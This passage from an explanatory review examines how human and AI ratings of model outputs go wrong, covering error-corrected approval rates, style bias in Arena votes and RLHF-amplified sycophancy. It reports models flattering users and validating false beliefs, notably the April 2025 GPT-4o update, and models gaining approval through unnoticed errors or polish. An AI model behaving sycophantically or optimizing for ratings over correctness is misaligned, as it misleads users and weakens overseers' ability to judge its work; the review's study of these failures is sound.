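The first term counts correct outputs that raters rightly accept, and the second counts wrong outputs that they let through. A developer observes the approval rate but wants to know p. Rearranging gives:

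p = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models, and the same calculation works for human raters.

Suppose tests show that raters accept 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If they accept 65% of a model's outputs, then p, the share that are correct, is (0.65 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.5. Raters then accept 75% of a new model's outputs. Using the old error rates, the developer calculates that p has risen to (0.75 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.7. But if the new model's mistakes are harder to see and raters accept 60% of them, p is (0.75 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), which is still 0.5.

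| Per 100 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Correct outputs approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 20 | 30 |
| Total approved | 65 | 75 |
| Correct outputs, as estimated with the old FPR | 50 | 70 |

The new model is no more accurate, and approval rose only because raters approved ten more wrong outputs. Approval could rise even if the model got worse. If only 40 of the new model's 100 outputs were correct, raters would approve 36 of those and 36 of the 60 wrong ones, for a total of 72.

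An approval rate can also match the true rate by accident. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an AI model called Zephyr labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was the correct share only because its mistakes canceled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones.

The correction becomes more sensitive to errors in the measured approval rate as the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks. An error of one point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of p by two points when the gap is 0.5, and by more than three when it is 0.3. When the gap is zero, raters accept right and wrong outputs equally often, so their approval provides no information about p. For the same reason, *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that when an AI judge misses most errors, a report of almost no errors does not indicate how many there are.

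Error rates change from one model's text to another's, at least when the judge is an AI. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two small models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. Human raters' error rates may vary less, but a developer would have to measure them to know. Raters therefore need a new test whenever the kind of text changes, including when a new model writes it.

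### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may make such a test too easy. Inserting a mistake into a finished text can disrupt its flow, which a reader might notice without understanding the subject. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, then asked people to read 50 of the altered passages. The readers judged that 34% of the passages didn't flow properly from one sentence to the next. AI review systems also did worse on real mistakes in papers than on the planted contradictions.

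Planted errors can also be neater than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared students' faulty programs with imitations written by AI models. The imitations tended to contain one textbook mistake, such as a wrong condition, while the students' mistakes were more varied and harder to classify. Annotators took 84% of the imitations for students' work, so planted errors can look authentic without being representative of the errors people make.

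AI text gives a further reason to expect planted errors to differ from natural ones, since training on ratings tends to remove the mistakes that raters notice and leave those they miss. Someone planting errors can only use ones they think of, and will tend to choose ones that a person would recognize. If raters catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, the test underestimates the FPR, and the developer will then overestimate p.

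A better test uses the new model's own mistakes. A developer can take a sample of the model's outputs, establish which are correct by running thorough tests or giving specialists plenty of time, and see which ones ordinary raters accept under ordinary conditions. This is expensive, partly because measuring the FPR well takes many wrong outputs. In the example above, an FPR of 0.6 measured on 50 wrong outputs would leave the estimate of p uncertain by about 23 percentage points in either direction, even if the developer knew the TPR and the approval rate exactly. With 500 wrong outputs, the uncertainty would fall to about 7 points.

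## Do length, polish and a confident tone raise ratings without better content?

Researchers can test whether style sways raters by having a model answer the same questions in different styles and comparing the ratings, but they have to check that the content stays the same. Voting sites supply far more data, but nobody there controls which answers are long or confident, so it is harder to tell whether voters rewarded the style or something useful that came with it.

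### Confident answers and missed errors

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They also used instructions to write with long words and technical terms, or in language simple enough for a child. They collected 1,500 outputs, including a baseline with no style instruction.

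One group of crowdworkers scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex it sounded. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style, but the instructions sometimes changed the content too. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model writing in its cautious style wrote that it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The researchers therefore checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, about 60 in each style. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

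| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious outputs than in the assertive ones, but the researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious outputs as in the assertive ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they missed at least 43% of the wrong cautious outputs, 79% of the wrong baseline outputs and 91% of the wrong assertive outputs.

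These rates are rough because so few outputs were checked. The figures for the baseline and assertive styles differ by about two outputs. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The contrast between cautious and assertive outputs is more secure. Crowdworkers reported over two-thirds fewer errors in the assertive outputs than in the cautious ones, and equal accuracy in the two styles would not explain that drop.

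Inattention probably doesn't explain this. In a related experiment, crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer to a different question, and they rated it lower than the answer beside it over 97% of the time. Lack of time may be part of the explanation. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid 60 pence for checking two outputs, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. That is less than three minutes per pair, so they often had little besides the tone to judge by.

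Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the answers to the wrong question, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is good and then look for errors accordingly. If so, raters' overall impression of an answer will affect their accuracy ratings even when they are asked about accuracy separately.

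Factual errors had little influence on the overall scores, while refusals to answer lowered them the most. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality and complexity had one of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations can't show whether an assertive tone raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive. Models told to sound cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% at baseline, so their outputs deserved some of their low scores.

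Hosking and colleagues report that Kabir and colleagues (2023) found people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' verbose, chatty style. But these percentages don't establish that people preferred wrong answers, because 48% of the answers contained no errors and people could have chosen ChatGPT only when it was right. To know how often style hid an error, we would need the share of wrong answers that people preferred.

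Style can also decide which text readers prefer when they find the content equally good. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), GPT-4o and disabled volunteers recruited online marked and corrected demeaning language in short stories about disabled people. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets of annotations. They agreed with both equally but preferred the AI's for its consistency and accessible style, though they also valued the emotional depth of the human annotations. Their preference may be reasonable, because an explanation that is easier to follow is more useful. The comparison may also have favored the AI, since the human version combined several people's responses, which makes consistency harder to achieve.

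### Measuring the effect of style on votes

Arena began adjusting its rankings for style in 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran the site. The method, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), is called style control. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each feature of style:

P(A beats B) = σ(score(A) − score(B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each weight w shows how strongly its feature is associated with winning, holding the other terms constant. The regression estimates the weights and the models' scores together from the votes. A model's adjusted score is an estimate of how it would do against opponents that wrote in the same style.

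LMSYS first divides the difference in each feature by the total for both answers. For length, this is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good opponent would win about 56% of the time. An answer that instead exceeded its opponent by one standard deviation in lists would win less than 51% of the time. Lists seem more important when the regression leaves out length (their weight is then 0.111) because longer answers tend to contain more of them.

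The effect on a single vote is modest, but it can change rankings a lot when models have similar scores. Five models that had shared 6th place ranged from 4th to 18th after the adjustment. The table shows how some models' ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for length, formatting or both.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
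| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

By April 2025, the weight for length had barely moved, at 0.238, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.03, according to *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena, as the site was then called. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the weights as fairly stable from then until late July. The style-controlled ranking was the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The leaderboard for answers that draw on web searches is an exception. In August 2025, the site noticed that style affected votes differently there and went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

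Tone is also correlated with winning. LMArena had a Gemini model classify the tone of chatbot replies, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena thinks this is because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models used which tone. Emojis made almost no difference in the regression.

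Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports similar results for newer models on a separate platform, where people vote during ordinary conversations with a chatbot. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, fell from first to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted only for formatting. Through the developer API, o3 often returned plain text without markdown, so it may have lost votes partly because of how its answers looked.

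### Llama 4 on the Arena

If votes depend on style, a developer can gain votes by adapting a model to what voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to optimize for human preference. They published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the openly released version of Maverick to the Arena, and changed their policies. By April 2026, the policy allowed only models generally available to the public on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

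The experimental version was one of the models that dropped in rank when LMArena adjusted for formatting, length and tone, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This would be expected if Meta's customization had affected style, but it doesn't show how much of the model's success came from style. Measuring that would require voters to compare the two versions' answers to the same questions, and someone to check which answers were correct.

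A developer who looked up Maverick's score and downloaded the public version would have received a different model from the one people had voted for. Style control can reduce the credit a model gets for its formatting, but it can't correct for testing a different version.

### Why style might affect judgments of truth

One proposed explanation is that text feels truer when it is easy to read. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". On this account, readers mistake that ease for a sign that a claim is familiar or correct. Clear headings and smooth prose could then make a false answer more believable without adding evidence for it.

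The evidence that easy reading makes AI text feel truer is weak. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of simply worded outputs and 4.4% of complex ones, a difference too small to mean much. If easy reading made text feel truer, they should have reported fewer errors in the simple outputs. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple outputs and 18.6% of the complex ones, so the simple outputs may have been somewhat less accurate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Simple wording also made the outputs sound less assertive, which could have canceled out any benefit from easier reading.

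Reading ease doesn't readily explain the effect of length either. Longer text takes more effort to read, yet in the confidence study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers.

Hosking and colleagues suggest instead that readers form an impression of the speaker. Sociolinguists have long studied how style and accent affect judgments of a person's intelligence and trustworthiness, and one study found that people regard non-native speakers as less credible. Readers might likewise assume an assertive answer comes from someone who knows the subject. This explanation fits the results for tone better than reading ease does, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers didn't ask the crowdworkers how knowledgeable the writer seemed, or compare their reactions with reactions to the same text under a human name.

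Readers may also treat signs of effort as signs of quality. After adjusting for length and formatting, Scale AI found that people preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suspects that people took the delay to mean the model was thinking harder. But the slower models may instead have given better answers in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

### The case for rewarding length and formatting

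A longer answer can cover a question more fully, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Raters who reward these qualities may be doing their job. Whether they should also reward layout for its own sake depends on what the developer wants from the rating. In their study of research reports, Lv and colleagues told raters to give no credit for length or formatting alone, but someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use might reasonably care about both.

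Some datasets have separate ratings for length and quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on separate scales, then said which of two answers was better. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale. Some of these differences could be matters of style, but we can't tell how many from this figure alone.

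People may also favor length less than AI judges do. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model compares other models' outputs with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which output this judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

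It is hard to tell from voting data whether raters prefer longer answers or just better ones, since better models may also write more. Liu (2026) examined this in about 98,000 Arena votes from 2025. A regression that used only style, with no information about which models were competing, gave word count a weight of 0.58 in matches between models of very different strength. The weight fell to 0.14 in matches between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent reward for length therefore seems to have come from stronger models writing longer answers.

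Style still predicted some of the votes between evenly matched models. The AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, was 0.585 for style and 0.53 for the models' overall win rates. Paragraph structure and bullet points mattered more than before. An AUC of 0.585 is only slightly better than guessing, so Liu overstates the result by concluding that formatting decides the winner in close matches and calling the top of the leaderboard a "beauty pageant". Matching models by win rate also doesn't match them by quality, because win rates already include any votes gained through style.

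Arena's style control deals with part of this problem because each model has its own score in the regression. If a strong model writes long answers to every question, its score can account for its wins. The weight for length then depends mainly on cases where a model's answer was longer than usual relative to its opponent's. But those longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. If voters favor the explanation, the regression will attribute some of that preference to length, and style control will then lower the scores of models that often explain their reasoning.

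Suppose two models have equal scores after style control, but the one that writes longer answers wins 56% of their matches. Raters could be rewarding padding, useful detail or some of each, and the votes and regression weights would be the same in every case. An adjusted ranking is therefore not necessarily closer to true quality than an unadjusted one. The two rankings measure different things, and a developer who cares about thoroughness may want to look at both.

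Adjusting for an answer's position is easier to defend than adjusting for its length. In 2026, Arena found that voters in some of its matches favored whichever answer appeared on the left. Moving an answer to the left can't make it better, so removing this advantage doesn't risk removing deserved credit. Determining whether length itself raises ratings would take an experiment that showed voters the same content with randomly assigned lengths or formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

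### Longer answers and factual errors

More detail gives a model more chances to be wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated system split each biography into factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, a Google search. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

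GPT-4o's accuracy fell as it wrote more, mainly because it ran out of facts it could state reliably. Accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Early mistakes had little lasting effect. When GPT-4o continued biographies whose first sentence contained altered facts, such as a changed date of birth, about 91% of its later claims were correct, the same as when the opening was unaltered. Having more text to keep track of didn't make new claims less accurate either.

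Higher accuracy doesn't make the shorter biography better for every reader. Suppose a biography contains 12 claims per 100 words. At the accuracy rates above, a 100-word version would have about 11 correct claims and fewer than one wrong one, while a 500-word version would have about 54 correct claims and six wrong ones. Someone who wants background may prefer the longer version, but someone who will repeat its claims in print may not. A rater who doesn't check the claims will see the extra detail but may miss the extra errors, so a higher rating for the longer version can reflect both useful detail and unnoticed mistakes.

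The decline in accuracy is also small enough that mistakes by the checking system, which matched human fact-checkers on 89.3% of claims, could matter. Random mistakes wouldn't create a steady decline, but longer biographies may include more obscure facts, and the system counts any claim it can't find support for as an error. Some of the decline could therefore come from true claims that are hard to look up. The results are for only one model, released in 2024, and a model with more knowledge of a subject should be able to write more before it runs out of reliable facts.

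## Do raters reward text that agrees with them?

Raters can also favor an answer because it agrees with the user. Agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. But raters may also reward sycophantic answers, which agree when they should disagree, and training on those ratings may make models more sycophantic.

### Early evidence from preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, then fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices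 left out of the fitting, which made it roughly as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that most increased an answer's chance of winning, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

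To see what raters do when truth and agreement conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only ten percent of their brain. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the user was wrong. The other agreed with the user, and the researchers made it persuasive by sampling 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared the two answers. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, and the researchers called the share of sycophantic choices "non-negligible".

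Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human ratings, scored the same kind of pairs. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, and higher than a bare correction 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. A reader might reasonably want an explanation, so the 95% figure mixes a preference for agreement with a preference for detail.

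The researchers also told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers for each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have picked one only about 25% of the time, so truthful answers were usually available.

### How training amplifies a small preference

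In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training turns a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. They used the standard description of RLHF, in which training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets how much weight reward gets relative to the penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving an answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they add to 1.

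Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. When β is small:

change in the probability of agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

Cov(A, r) is the covariance between agreement and reward across the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers earn more reward on average. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then:

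Cov(A, r) = p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers then earn 0.2 more reward than correcting ones. The covariance between agreement and reward is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.042, so training with β = 1 raises agreement by about four percentage points. The table shows the exact results for stronger training, assuming that reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects.

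| β | Probability of agreeing with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters in this example are nearly indifferent, yet a strongly trained model almost always agrees. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward lead would raise that to about 7% at β = 10.

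The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers depends on everything raters value. If agreement adds 0.2 to an answer's reward and truth adds 0.3, correcting answers score 0.1 higher, and training with β = 10 reduces agreement from 30% to 14%. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whole training methods. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

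An occasional strong preference can also outweigh many mild ones. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 55% of the time but loses to a tenth, unusually good correction 98% of the time. If the ten corrections are equally likely, the agreeing answer trails them by about 0.2 log-odds on average. Weak training would then reduce agreement, even though a majority of raters preferred the agreeing answer to nine of the ten corrections.

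Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or told the model that its first answer was mistaken. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several ordinary answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and fell on the others, so the formula predicted the direction of the change. But these scores came from reward models, which can differ from the raters whose choices they were trained on.

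As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the lead exactly and leave agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this in training, and the method would need software that reliably recognizes both false beliefs and subtle agreement with them.

### When agreement is warranted

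Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that raters teach models to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreement is a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. They used a Gemini model to find users' claims in three preference datasets, judge whether each claim was valid, and score how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement.

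The raters in HH-RLHF were crowdworkers who took the user's role. Those in Chatbot Arena were real users, and those in Community Alignment were annotators in five countries. The table compares the answers that raters preferred with the ones they rejected.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
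| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this preference was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in the Arena. In all three datasets, preferred answers were also less likely than rejected ones to wrongly contradict the user.

The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin in favor of the more agreeable answer was +23.4 points in the Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these categories may be small, because the study includes any with more than 100 comparisons. At that size, a margin would be uncertain by roughly 13 points either way.

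The contrast between the Arena and Community Alignment also doesn't hold for every kind of mistake, so it would be too simple to call one group of raters sycophantic and the other not. When a user with an invalid claim seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5 points in the Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. American annotators in Community Alignment favored agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points.

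A language model did the grading, so some of the margins may reflect its mistakes. In judging whether agreement was inappropriate, it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers. In all 24 disagreements, the model flagged an answer that the majority did not. Deciding which of two answers is more agreeable seems harder, since three AI graders that compared the same pairs had kappas of only 0.29 to 0.41 with one another. But all three found positive overall margins in every dataset, so the direction doesn't depend on the choice of grader. If the graders' mistakes were random, they made the margins look smaller than they are.

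### Can small margins still matter?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak. When they counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in the Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But these margins are small partly because the two answers in a pair usually got the same verdict. A reward model learns whether to favor inappropriate agreement mainly from pairs in which only one answer shows it. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, shows how often that answer won.

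| Dataset | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer did | Win rate of the inappropriately agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

The Arena's 55% preference matches the one in the numerical example above, where training with β = 10 raised agreement with a false belief from 30% to 76%. A two-point margin is therefore compatible with a large effect after training, but it doesn't prove that one will occur. The agreeing answers may have won for other reasons, such as better writing, and a good reward model might learn those reasons instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference data, but they warn that rewarding agreement even with valid claims could teach a model to agree in general.

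Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for this amplification in three families of open models: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. They ran three sycophancy tests on the versions released from each stage of training. The table gives the average sycophancy rate across the three families.

| Sycophantic behavior | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
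|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them on personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy existed before this training. In these models, either preference training was too weak to amplify the raters' bias much, or a preference for correct answers offset it.

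This is good evidence against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but weaker evidence about human raters. Other AI models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, and they may have passed on habits that raters once rewarded. AI models also made some of the preference judgments for OLMo 3. In all three families, the preferred answers still scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

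Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't reliably remove the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for its models, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the judge's preferences still rewarded sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose grading rules stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the rules stressed the opposite values. They had picked 20 values they expected to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

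### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 is the best-documented case of user ratings apparently making a widely used model more sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account of the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, which reported that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

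The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The covariance result shows how that could happen. If answers that correct the user scored higher on the primary signal, and answers that agree with the user scored higher on the ratings, giving the ratings more weight could make agreeing answers score higher overall.

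But OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the votes, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Later tests make it plausible that memory contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points.

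OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other checks before launch missed the problem. Its small trial measured whether users liked the new model, but couldn't show whether they liked it for being helpful or flattering. OpenAI also overrode expert testers who were uneasy about the model, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

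User feedback also helped expose the fault. OpenAI monitored this feedback and other signals over the weekend after the launch, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about a model's behavior, even when trial users like the model.

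### How people rate sycophantic advice

A thumbs up doesn't show whether advice helped the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to study how sycophantic advice affects people.

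Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title describes two experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict, and answered questions from the person's point of view. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how average ratings in the sycophantic condition differed from those in the other.

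| Participants' rating | Someone else's conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they (or the person asking) were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants therefore gave higher ratings to advice that made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's stated intentions soon after they read a reply or chatted, so the effect on their relationships could be smaller or larger.

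A high rating for a supportive reply isn't always a mistake, since some people who describe a quarrel mainly want comfort. But in the first experiment, the two replies disagreed about who was at fault, and raters gave higher ratings to the one that contradicted the Reddit verdict. That verdict is an imperfect standard for judging fault, and the researchers note that it probably reflects American norms.

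Sycophantic advice may also make its own faults harder for the user to see. If a reply convinces a user that they were right in a quarrel, they will probably find it accurate. The other person in the quarrel might disagree, but only the user rates the reply.

### Rating answers to one's own questions

On the Arena and in ChatGPT, people normally rate answers to their own questions, while many paid annotators rate answers to other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models. Independent raters might still favor an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, but they are less likely to share a user's mistaken belief.

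This difference could reverse which answer the reward favors. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. If the users who stated the belief do the rating, the agreeing answer's reward is 0.85 higher. If independent raters do it and one in five of them shares the belief, the agreeing answer wins 46% of comparisons and its reward is 0.16 lower, so training would make the model more likely to correct the user.

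Some of the evidence fits the conjecture. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test, who had not stated the misconceptions themselves, tended to prefer the correction. Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But the two groups judged different questions and answers, so the difference in their preferences may have little to do with who asked.

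Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised quality ratings by the same 9% whether the conflict was the participant's own or someone else's. This seems to count against the idea that users reward agreement more than independent raters do, but the comparison has two problems. Participants who read about someone else's conflict had to take that person's point of view, which may have made them judge more like users than like independent raters. They also rated a single written reply, while the others rated a model after a conversation. A direct test would give the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters the same instructions and the same pairs of answers, using questions where the user's belief is known to be false.

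Even if independent raters are less prone to reward sycophancy, they lack information that users have. An independent rater can check whether a user has misunderstood a medical fact, but may not know whether a suggested apology would suit the friend the user quarreled with.

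## Do experts judge AI text better than lay readers?

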